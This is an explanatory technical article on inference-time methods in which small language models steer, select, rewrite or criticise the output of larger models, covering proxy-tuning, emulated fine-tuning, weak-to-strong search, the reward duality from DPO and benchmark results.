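# Inference-time methods in which small models steer or correct large models

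## How a small model can influence a large one without retraining it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers set during training, and the usual way to change its behaviour is to alter them through further training. Inference means running a trained model, and inference-time methods influence the model's output while it runs, without changing its weights. In one family of these methods, a much smaller model shifts the large model's word probabilities, chooses among its drafts, writes some of its words, or rewrites or criticises its answers.

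The main reason to steer a large model with a small one is that retraining the large one is expensive. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) cites Tulu 3, an open model with 405 billion parameters, for which a single late stage of training took 11,776 H100 GPU hours. The other reason is that many companies sell the use of a model but keep its weights private, so outsiders cannot retrain it, as *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out.

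The target model is the large model whose output we want to change. The guide is the small model, or pair of small models, that steers the target model during generation.

### Tokens, probabilities and training

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "unicorn", which is split into two tokens, "unic" and "orn". A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use, and models from different developers often have different vocabularies. At each position in a text, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the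 probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so researchers mostly work with log-probabilities. A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. Some papers add and subtract logits and others use log-probabilities, but the method is therefore the same.

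Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but often fails to do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers of the desired kind. Preference training follows, using comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's preferences so that it can score answers, then tune the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and tunes the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

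Preference training usually includes a brake on how far the model may drift from its starting point. The measure of drift is KL divergence. One draws texts y from the new model, subtracts each text's log-probability under the old model from its log-probability under the new one, and averages:

KL(new ‖ old) = average of [log p_new(y) − log p_old(y)]

The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It grows as the new model writes text that the old one gave low probability.

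The central quantity in several inference-time methods is the log-probability difference between two versions of a small model, one fine-tuned and one not. For a given text, it is the log-probability the tuned model gives the text minus the one the untuned model gives it. A positive difference means that fine-tuning made the text more likely. The difference can be used as a score, called an implicit reward, which anyone who has both models can compute without training a reward model.

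### Ways of acting on the target

The most direct intervention is on the token probabilities. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it emulated fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues call essentially the same rule proxy-tuning. At every token it sets

log p_new = log p_target + (log p_tuned − log p_untuned) + constant

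where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that only two words can come next, and that the target gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The untuned small model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the tuned one 0.2 and 0.8. Fine-tuning has divided the first word's probability by three and doubled the second's. The same factors turn the target's figures into 0.27 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.6 after rescaling, and the second word now leads.

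The hope is that the large model supplies the knowledge and the small pair supplies the ability to respond appropriately. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small tuned model answers with a place, but the wrong city. The large base model has the facts but fails to answer the question asked. The difference between the two small models' predictions favours places over years, and adding it to the large model's predictions produces the correct city.

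This arithmetic requires the target's probabilities and, in its basic form, a vocabulary that all three models share, though both requirements can be relaxed. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with only its five highest log-probabilities at each step, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) handles mismatched vocabularies by combining predictions over bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each pass through the large model requires two passes through small models. Speculative decoding, in which the small tuned model proposes a block of tokens for the other models to check at once, made Mitchell and colleagues' version nearly 2.5 times faster with identical output.

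Selection leaves the target's probabilities unchanged. The simplest form, best-of-N, samples N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) selects while the answer is being written. The target writes several continuations of a few tokens each, the pair of small models scores each partial text by the difference between their log-probabilities, and the search continues only the best. In one setting, it keeps four partial texts and samples four five-token continuations of each, so it discards twelve of every sixteen candidates. The small models can use a different vocabulary from the target's because they score ordinary text. The target's owner only has to let users continue a partial text. If the service returns only whole answers, the method becomes best-of-N.

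A small model can also write part of the answer itself. In Nudging, a method by Fei and colleagues, the large model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. This affects about 10% of the tokens and increases the running time by about 15%. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), the small model writes the opening of the answer and the large model continues from there.

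A corrector is a small model that reads the question and the target's finished answer, then writes a revised answer. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a corrector on triples of question, original answer and improved answer. Because it neither uses nor changes the target's weights, the compute needed to train it does not grow with the target's size. An earlier corrector, in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (2023), had 250 million parameters and combined and edited several drafts from a 62-billion-parameter model.

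The small model has less to do when it only criticizes, because the large model does the revising. *RL4F* (2023) trained a critic to write comments that helped a fixed model repair its answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the large model answers, the small model comments, and the large model answers again given the comment. The small model does not need to know the solution, since pointing out that a condition is missing may be enough, but a misleading comment can do harm.

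Some methods adjust the target model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. This requires more access to the model than working with its logits or text. Copying adjustments directly from one model to another also requires the two to have the same internal dimensions, a restriction that *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) tries to remove.

Weight extrapolation differs from the other methods because it changes the model's weights once, before anyone uses the model, and needs no guide when the model runs. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from two checkpoints (saved copies) of one model, taken before and after preference training, and moves the weights further in the direction that training moved them. Both checkpoints are the same size. The method belongs with the others only because it produces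 a stronger model from a weaker one without further training.

| Way of acting | Access to the target | Shared vocabulary | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting token probabilities | Logits or log-probabilities at each token | Yes, unless a conversion to bytes bridges the gap | Two small-model passes per token |
| Selecting among drafts | Text only | No | Several target drafts for each one kept, plus scoring by the small pair |
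| Writing some tokens (Nudging) | Text and the probability of the likeliest token | No | About 15% more running time |
| Rewriting | Text only | No | One answer from the corrector; more target drafts if it reads several |
| Criticising | Text only | No | One critique, and a second answer from the target |
| Weight extrapolation | Full weights of two checkpoints | Same model throughout | None |

The methods vary more than the cost column shows. Shifting, for example, doesn't have to happen at every token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), which steers with a reward signal, found that intervening on 20% of tokens could be enough for strong base models.

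### Two senses of "weak"

Researchers routinely call the guide weak and the target strong, but "weak" can mean either having fewer parameters or being worse at the task. A model is often weak in only one of these senses. On AlpacaFarm, a test of open-ended instructions, Liu and colleagues report a win rate of 82.5% for the tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 3.7% for the untuned one with 70 billion. If the small model improves the large one, the experiment shows that the effects of training can carry over from one model size to another. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can supervise one that is better at the task.

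Other experiments do use a guide that is weak in both senses. Jin and colleagues used a critic that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt, while the model it criticised solved about 72%. Zhou and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that scored about 10% on AlpacaEval 2.0 to steer a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that scored 34.4%. These scores are length-controlled win rates, meaning the share of comparisons a model wins when another model is the judge, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers. In weight extrapolation, the models are the same size, so "weak" can only mean less well aligned.

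The term "weak-to-strong" was used earlier for a training method. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a strong model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. Training-time weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong model (the student) outperforms the small one (the supervisor). The researchers also fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels to serve as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, it is one half. This method changes the strong model's weights, and the weak model has no part in the answers the strong model later gives.

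### Forerunners, 2021 and 2022

The method of adding one small model's logits and subtracting another's predates the chatbots it now steers. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one small model, the "expert", on non-toxic comments and another, the "anti-expert", on toxic ones. They subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by an adjustable strength, and added the result to the logits of a larger GPT-2 model. The chance that an automatic classifier would rate at least one of 25 continuations toxic fell from 52% to about 12%. Proxy-tuning, whose paper has the same first author, Alisa Liu, differs mainly in replacing the anti-expert with an untuned small model.

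Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, subtracts the small model's log-probabilities from the large one's, on the theory that faults such as repetition are worse in small models. Subtraction alone can fail when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to one, so the difference is close to zero and an implausible token can score higher. The method therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. Liu and colleagues observe that emulated fine-tuning contains the same contrast, since its terms can be regrouped as the small tuned model's log-probabilities plus the difference between those of the large and small untuned models. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) extends the idea beyond language, steering large image and video generators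 with the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of these methods differ in design, so good results support different conclusions. A derivation proves what follows from its assumptions, such as that fine-tuning finds the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. It cannot establish whether what a small model learned in fine-tuning resembles what the large one would have learned. Controlled experiments provide better evidence on that question. Researchers choose a scoring function, called the gold reward, and treat it as the truth, using it both to create training preferences and to grade the results. They can then compare steering with direct fine-tuning of the large model, but the tasks are rather artificial.

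Before-and-after trials compare a large model's original answers with versions corrected by a small model. They can cover many large models, including commercial ones, but they often rely on another model as judge. Without a control, they also cannot show whether an improvement came from the small model in particular or would have come from having any model revise the answers. Tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, keep the judge's preferences from affecting the result. They are also the clearest way to find out whether a small model that is worse at a task than the large one can still help with it.

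Most papers test only a few model pairs, so readers can't tell how typical those pairs are. Audits address this by testing a method across many pairs. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) ran a Nudging-style method across nine models and six datasets, and found that guidance improved results for some combinations and made them much worse for others. The remaining design compares weak guidance during generation with training on weak labels, ideally using the same weak model and task. Only this comparison can show whether keeping the weak model out of training helps or hurts.

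## What the mathematics of log-probability differences guarantees

Emulated fine-tuning and weak-to-strong search use the same derivation, which treats fine-tuning as an optimisation problem with an exact solution, then rearranges that solution to recover a reward from a tuned and an untuned model. The derivation assumes a single untuned model. Steering a large model with a small pair introduces a second untuned model, which causes most of the gaps between the theory and the methods.

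### From a reward to a model, and back

Suppose that a reward function r gives every answer y to a prompt a number, higher for better answers. A developer wants a model that earns high rewards without drifting far from the untuned model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the usual statement of this goal, which is to choose the model p that maximises

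average of r(y) over answers from p − β × KL(p ‖ p_untuned)

The number β sets the price of drifting. To find the best p, consider a candidate that multiplies each answer's untuned probability by an exponential of its reward:

p\*(y) = p_untuned(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p_untuned(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

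r(y) = β × log [p\*(y) / p_untuned(y)] + β × log Z

Now substitute this expression for r(y) in the developer's goal. The untuned probabilities cancel, leaving

β × log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term does not depend on p. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum lies at p = p\*. Perfect fine-tuning therefore keeps the untuned model's answers and reweights them by reward. If the untuned model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards are 1 and 0, the better answer has a probability of 73% after tuning when β is 1 and 88% when β is 0.5.

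Researchers call the rearranged equation the duality between rewards and language models. Its last term, β × log Z, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. This avoids computing Z, which would require an infeasible sum over every possible answer. DPO relies on this cancellation. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. Replacing the rewards with log-probability differences gives a formula that a developer can fit directly to people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this loses no generality, because for any reward function, some model has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a term depending on the prompt.

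### Why every fine-tuned model has an implicit reward

Many developers fine-tune on example answers and never write down a reward. The duality still applies, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Take any tuned model and its untuned version, and define the reward as

r(y) = β × log [p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y)]

Substituting this reward into the formula for p\* gives the tuned model itself, because the exponential cancels the logarithm and Z equals one. The tuned model is therefore the optimum for this reward by construction. The only condition is that the untuned model gives nonzero probability to everything the tuned model might write, which the softmax ensures.

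The identity holds for every pair of models, so it can't reveal much about what people want. If someone fine-tuned a model on misspelt text, its implicit reward would be high for spelling mistakes. To conclude that people prefer high-scoring answers, we also need to know that the training data reflected their preferences and that training came close to the optimum. The Bradley-Terry model, a further assumption, gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a group in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), who extend the duality to individual tokens in *From r to Q*, warn that the reward implied by an arbitrary language model "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

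The score is also informative only for comparing answers to the same prompt, because it has no natural zero. The log-probability difference, averaged over text from the untuned model, equals −KL(p_untuned ‖ p_tuned). This is negative whenever fine-tuning changed the output distribution, so a negative score is not a sign of a bad answer.

A tuned and untuned pair of small models can rank answers correctly even if neither model could have written the good ones. Suppose the untuned model gives every correct answer a probability of one in a billion, and fine-tuning doubles it while barely changing the wrong answers. The tuned model still almost never solves the problem, but the log-probability difference is higher for every correct answer than for any wrong one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and test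 it on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They trained a model with one billion parameters to prefer valid routes. Its implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new test pairs, but the model never wrote a valid route itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) report a similar mismatch between solving and ranking in mathematics in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Of the scoring models they trained, the only one that became better at solving problems was the worst at ranking candidate solutions.

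### Putting a larger model into the formula

Emulated fine-tuning takes the small pair's implicit reward and measures drift from the target model instead of from the small untuned model. The closed-form solution has the same shape as before, with the target's probabilities in front:

p_new(y) = p_target(y) × [p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y)] / Z

β cancels because the implicit reward contains it as a factor and the solution divides by it. Z no longer equals one because the target and the small untuned model make different predictions. Rafailov and colleagues write the rule in the 2024 paper with an adjustable power on the ratio. Squaring the ratio has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the target. Rewards can also be averaged, which let Mitchell and colleagues mix the log-probability differences of a model tuned for helpfulness and one tuned for harmlessness.

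Mitchell and colleagues' question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace shows what the rule keeps from each model. Suppose that the next word must be "1955" (the year of his birth), "Paris" (the correct city) or "Boston", with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Target | Small untuned | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Target × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
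| Paris | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Boston | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The target's most likely word is the year, which doesn't answer the question. Fine-tuning cut the small model's probability for the year by a factor of ten, and applying the same cut to the target puts "Paris" well ahead. Both small models give "Boston" a higher probability than "Paris", but this does little harm because dividing one model's probabilities by the other's removes most of the shared error.

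If only the small tuned model changes, to 0.05 for "1955", 0.10 for "Paris" and 0.85 for "Boston", the ratios become 0.10, 0.50 and 2.83, and the results are about 0.09, 0.38 and 0.53. "Boston" now wins, although the target still gives "Paris" four times the probability of "Boston". The small pair overturns the target's choice between two words when fine-tuning shifts the odds towards the other word by a larger factor than the target's odds for its choice. In the table, the small model's odds in favour of "Boston" were 1.5 to 1 before fine-tuning and about 1.7 to 1 after it, a shift far too small to overcome the target's odds of 4 to 1 for "Paris". In the altered example, fine-tuning pushed the small model towards the wrong city, raising its odds for "Boston" more than fivefold, to 8.5 to 1. The rule therefore protects the target's knowledge from errors that the small model had before fine-tuning,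 but gives much less protection from errors that fine-tuning added.

The rule can also be unreliable for rare words. In its regrouped form, it multiplies the small tuned model's probability by the ratio of the target's probability to the small untuned model's. If the small untuned model gives a word a probability of one in a million and the target gives it one in a thousand, the word's probability rises a thousandfold before rescaling, and both estimates may be unreliable at that level. Mitchell and colleagues tried setting this multiplier to one for words outside the set the small tuned model rated most probable, which changed the results only slightly.

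### Normalising one token at a time

The formula for emulated fine-tuning applies to whole answers, and its normalizing constant Z is a sum over all possible answers, which is infeasible to compute. Mitchell and colleagues therefore approximate the formula by applying the rule to each token separately and rescaling the probabilities at every position. Both versions multiply the same target probabilities by the same ratios. The exact version then divides the result for every answer by the same Z, while the token-by-token version divides it by the product of the normalizing sums at each position, which varies between answers.

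In a toy example, an answer has an opening, "First" or "Clearly", and an ending that is right or wrong. The target model and the small untuned model each use the two openings equally often. The target ends correctly 90% of the time after "First" and 10% of the time after "Clearly", while the small model ends correctly half the time after either. Fine-tuning raises the small model's rate of correct endings to 90% after both openings and doesn't change how often it uses each opening. The ratio of tuned to untuned probability is therefore 1.8 for a right ending, 0.2 for a wrong one and 1 for either opening.

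| Answer | Target | Weight from the small pair | Exact rule | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First", right | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| "First", wrong | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Clearly", right | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| "Clearly", wrong | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Without steering, the target is right half the time. The exact rule makes it right 90% of the time, and the token-by-token rule about 74%. All of the difference comes from the opening. The exact rule starts 82% of answers with "First", because the target usually goes wrong after "Clearly". The token-by-token rule leaves the openings at 50% each, because the small model does equally well after both and so its ratio is the same for both. If the target and the small untuned model were identical, the sum at every position would be one and the two rules would agree.

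*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports a similar gap in real language models. When they are combined, scores normalised token by token differ significantly from scores normalised over whole texts. The paper's method instead extends many partial texts at once and favours those that look promising as whole texts. For combinations that reward agreement among the models, closer approximations to the whole-text distribution also brought better task results. Emulated fine-tuning divides by one of its three models instead of rewarding agreement among them all, so this evidence applies to it only by analogy.

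### What the score of an unfinished answer means

Weak-to-strong search has to score fragments of answers, although the reward in preference training applies to complete answers. To justify this, Zhou and colleagues build on a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, which claims that a language model's logits act as a Q-function, an estimate of the total future reward from choosing a given token. They derive that a fragment's log-probability difference acts as a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given position.

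The result takes only a few lines to derive. The probability that p\* gives a fragment is the sum of its probabilities for all the complete answers that begin that way. Each of those probabilities equals p_untuned(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing the sum by the untuned model's probability for the fragment turns it into an average:

p\*(fragment) / p_untuned(fragment) = [average of exp(r(y)/β) over the untuned model's endings] / Z

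Let V(fragment) be β times the logarithm of that average. Before the first token, the average runs over all answers and equals Z, so V(prompt) is β × log Z. Hence

β × log [p\*(fragment) / p_untuned(fragment)] = V(fragment) − V(prompt)

The score is therefore the rise in value, V, since the prompt. Because β × log Z was the highest attainable value of the developer's goal, V(fragment) is the highest value attainable from that point on. It equals the average reward the optimally tuned model receives from then on, minus the penalty for drift.

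Yuan and colleagues show that the formula holds for the implicit reward of any pair, however its developers trained it. They also show that V lies between the average reward of the untuned model's endings and the reward of the best ending, approaching the average when β is large and the best when β is small. With a small β, a fragment can score well because one rare ending is excellent, even if most are poor.

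Rafailov and colleagues planted two errors in a summary of an online post about a job interview, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from an entry-level post to a management one. The token-level scores of a model trained with DPO picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is a single example, though the paper includes others like it. The researchers also searched for the tuned model's most probable summaries, which their theory equates with searching for reward. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the model's win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more produced much longer and worse summaries.

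Both demonstrations used a model and its own untuned version. In weak-to-strong search, the target writes the endings, but V still averages over endings written by the small untuned model. Zhou and colleagues concede that this value is "not necessarily achievable by the searched policy", meaning the target as steered by the search. The appropriate value would average over the target's own endings. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the value as an average over the generating model's own endings and shows that reweighting each token by it samples exactly from the desired distribution.

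In the toy case, the openings "First" and "Clearly" have equal value for the small pair, because the small untuned model does equally well after both. Averaging the same weights over the target's endings gives 1.64 after "First" and 0.36 after "Clearly". The token-by-token rule divides out these same two numbers as normalising sums. The approximation in emulated fine-tuning and the flaw in the value argument are therefore the same error, because both come from using the small model's continuations in place of the target's.

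Best-of-N doesn't rely on this argument, because it scores only complete answers. Weak-to-strong search relies on it whenever it discards a partial answer, although it makes its final choice among complete answers. Emulated fine-tuning relies on it at every token and never compares complete answers.

### Does the small pair's reward suit the large model?

Suppose that developers tuned the small and large models to the optimum for the same reward, with the same β. The small pair's ratio would then equal exp(r(y)/β) divided by a constant. Multiplying the untuned large model's probabilities by this ratio and rescaling would reproduce the tuned large model exactly, if the rescaling is over whole answers.

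Supervised fine-tuning breaks this guarantee even when the small model learns to imitate the examples perfectly. Suppose that 90% of the example answers are polite, and that before training the small model was polite 30% of the time and the target 90%. Training brings the small model to 90%, which multiplies its probability of a polite answer by 3 and of any other answer by one seventh. Applying these factors to the target and renormalising makes it polite 99.5% of the time, whereas training it directly on the same examples would have left it at 90%. Emulated fine-tuning can therefore overshoot when the target already has much of the desired behaviour, because it applies the larger change that the small model needed.

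Small and large models should sometimes learn different things. If developers train a small model to decline questions about obscure history because it usually gets them wrong, the log-probability difference produced by that training favours declining. Adding that difference to a large model's predictions may suppress answers that the large model would have got right.

The small pair must also score the large model's text reliably. In ordinary preference training, the KL penalty helps with this because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain in the DPO paper, it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate. In emulated fine-tuning, however, the penalty keeps the output close to the large model's text, which may be quite different from anything in the small model's training.

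Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. A conventional reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit rewards from the same starting models ranked all the original pairs correctly but only about 2% of the paraphrased ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the preference had reversed. Razin and colleagues attribute this to competition among tokens. Raising the probability of one way to agree can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, including synonyms.

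That experiment was deliberately narrow and used only eight phrases. Razin and colleagues also trained six models of one to eight billion parameters on a large set of general preferences. Implicit rewards again did worse than conventional ones on paraphrased or translated test answers, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A change of topic may therefore be less dangerous for a small guide than a change of wording. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases and translations, so the weakness does appear on another model's text. The researchers did not use the scores to steer a model, so the tests don't measure how much the weakness matters in steering.

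The assumption of a shared vocabulary is the easiest to relax. The implicit reward of a whole text doesn't depend on it, and neither does the token-by-token rule when it is applied to bytes instead of tokens. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steers the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which comes from a different developer.

### How errors grow with length

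Even a slightly inaccurate score can substantially distort the distribution of long texts. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, each answer is a string of the letters a, b and c, and any answer containing c is unacceptable. Correct output would use a and b equally often, but the scorer overrates every fragment ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1, token-by-token reweighting produces an a 52.4% of the time. This is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 it means about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations above the correct average. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the output distribution and the correct one grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until the two differ substantially.

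In another of their examples, the scorer is accurate but one token late. Its score for each fragment ignores the latest token, so the score does not affect which token comes next, and the output is the same as with no guidance.

The paper also identifies a case in which the error in the output depends on the error in the scores but does not grow with length. This happens when the scores are the exact value function for some reward, even a somewhat wrong one. Log-probability differences meet this condition by construction, which may explain why such scores have sometimes guided generation better than separately trained value models. But they meet it only relative to the untuned model in the pair. For a different target, the condition holds only if the normalising sum equals one at every position, and in the toy case the sums were 1.64 and 0.36. The result therefore does not cover a small pair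 steering a large model. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse scores for a single base model, and their theorems do not bound the error of emulated fine-tuning.

Emulated fine-tuning already computes these sums to rescale the probabilities. Sums that are far from one and differ between alternative continuations would suggest that the token-by-token rule is departing from the exact one. The sums can't be used to check whether the small pair's reward was right.

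Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy lets the program delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it either extends the text, with probabilities set by the model and the scorer, or removes the last token, with a probability that depends on the current fragment's score. If the scores of complete answers are exact and those of fragments are always within a fixed factor of the correct values, the distribution of finished answers converges to the correct one. The number of steps the simplest version needs grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length. In their experiments, which included bracket sequences and short Python tests, the method usually matched the desired distribution better than token-by-token reweighting, but it used more computation.

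In principle, the method suits a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned. The pair's implicit reward for a complete answer is exact by definition, so backtracking could correct for the missing information about how the target would finish an answer. But the guarantee would require the pair's scores for partial answers to stay within a fixed factor of their values under the target, and the algebra doesn't ensure that for a long answer.

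## Experiments that add a small model's learned change to a large model's predictions

Several developers have released model families with an untuned and a tuned version at each size. Researchers can use these to test the derivation's assumption that a small model's learned change suits a large model. They steer the large untuned model with the small pair, then compare it with the large model that the developer tuned. This comparison measures how closely steering reproduces the effect of tuning the large model directly. Comparing the steered model with the small tuned model alone is equally important, because if the small model does as well, there is little reason to run the large one.

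### Separating the scale of pre-training from the scale of fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues designed emulated fine-tuning to find out which abilities come from pre-training at a larger scale and which come from fine-tuning at a larger scale. These effects are hard to separate in an ordinary tuned model because it went through both stages at the same size, but emulated fine-tuning can combine stages from different sizes. The method the paper calls up-scaling takes the difference in log-probabilities between a small tuned model and its untuned version, then adds it to the log-probabilities of a large untuned model. This approximates large-scale pre-training followed by small-scale fine-tuning. Down-scaling adds the difference between a large tuned model and its untuned version to a small untuned model. It has little practical use, because anyone who can do it already has the large tuned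 model, but it shows what large-scale fine-tuning contributes without large-scale pre-training.

Mitchell and colleagues tried both combinations in three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large untuned ones had 65, 70 and 180 billion. The largest tuned model available for Llama 1 had only 33 billion. Each combination answered 256 everyday requests from an Anthropic dialogue dataset and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with it. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

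On that scale, up-scaling reached nearly 0.7 for factuality, averaged over the families and datasets. It improved helpfulness less, whereas down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. This fits the common view that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to respond. The remaining 0.3 or so may partly reflect accuracy that comes from fine-tuning a large model and that a small pair can't supply, but normalising one token at a time also introduces errors, and the experiments can't separate the two causes.

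The result also depends on how well GPT-4 checks facts. Mitchell and colleagues had crowdworkers and GPT-4 judge whether each of 100 answers contained a factual error. The two agreed on 61% of the answers, which is not far above chance, since chance agreement is 50% when GPT-4 finds errors in about half the answers. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. GPT-4 was probably the better judge, but the evidence for that is the researchers' own verdicts on only 30 answers.

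Speculative decoding removes much of the slowdown from running three models. When a 7-billion-parameter pair steered Llama 2 70B on the ELI5 questions, having the small tuned model propose eight tokens at a time raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second. The large tuned model generated 9.3 tokens a second without speculative decoding. The technique works because the combined models' output differs from the small tuned model's at only a few tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of those differences was the calorie figure.

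### What "88% of the gap" measures

Liu and colleagues tested the same rule on standard benchmarks by using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair to steer the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. They compared the results with Meta's tuned versions. Besides AlpacaFarm, the tests were GSM, a set of arithmetic word problems; ToxiGen, which measures how often a model continues hateful text with more hateful text; and TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions in multiple-choice and open-ended forms. Steering closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and tuned models at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion.

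For each test, Liu and colleagues divided the steered model's gain over the large untuned model by the directly tuned model's gain. The 88% is the average of this ratio over five tests, and the ratio varied widely. Steering the 70-billion-parameter model closed 97% of the gap on AlpacaFarm and all of it on ToxiGen, but 65% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 53% on GSM. The ratio was 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA, because 85.1% of the steered model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 79.6% of the directly tuned model's.

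Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage knowledge that steering leaves intact. The steered model was truthful more often than the large tuned model (92.3% against 85.8%) and informative almost as often, so its advantage probably doesn't come from avoiding questions more. However, the small tuned model alone also had a higher overall score (81.3%) than the large tuned model, so direct tuning of the large model is a weak baseline on this test.

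The larger problem with the 88% is that Liu and colleagues measure improvement from the untuned model. Untuned models are so bad at following instructions that almost any tuned model closes most of the gap. By the same formula, the small tuned model closes 76% of it on its own. Mitchell and colleagues measure from the small tuned model instead, so their scale shows what the large model adds.

Two other groups tested proxy-tuning with Llama 2 models and found that the large model added very little to the small tuned model's performance. *CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) steered the 13-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter pair on six language tasks. The steered model's average accuracy was 70.58%, while the small tuned model alone scored 70.62%. *On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used mostly the same models on five tasks, where the steered model averaged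 44.43 and the small tuned model 44.13. The table gives published scores and the share of the gap closed from each starting point.

| Test | Large untuned | Small tuned | Large steered | Large tuned | Share closed from large untuned | Share closed from small tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 70B: AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM, chat models | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
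| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TriviaQA, models tuned for the task | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
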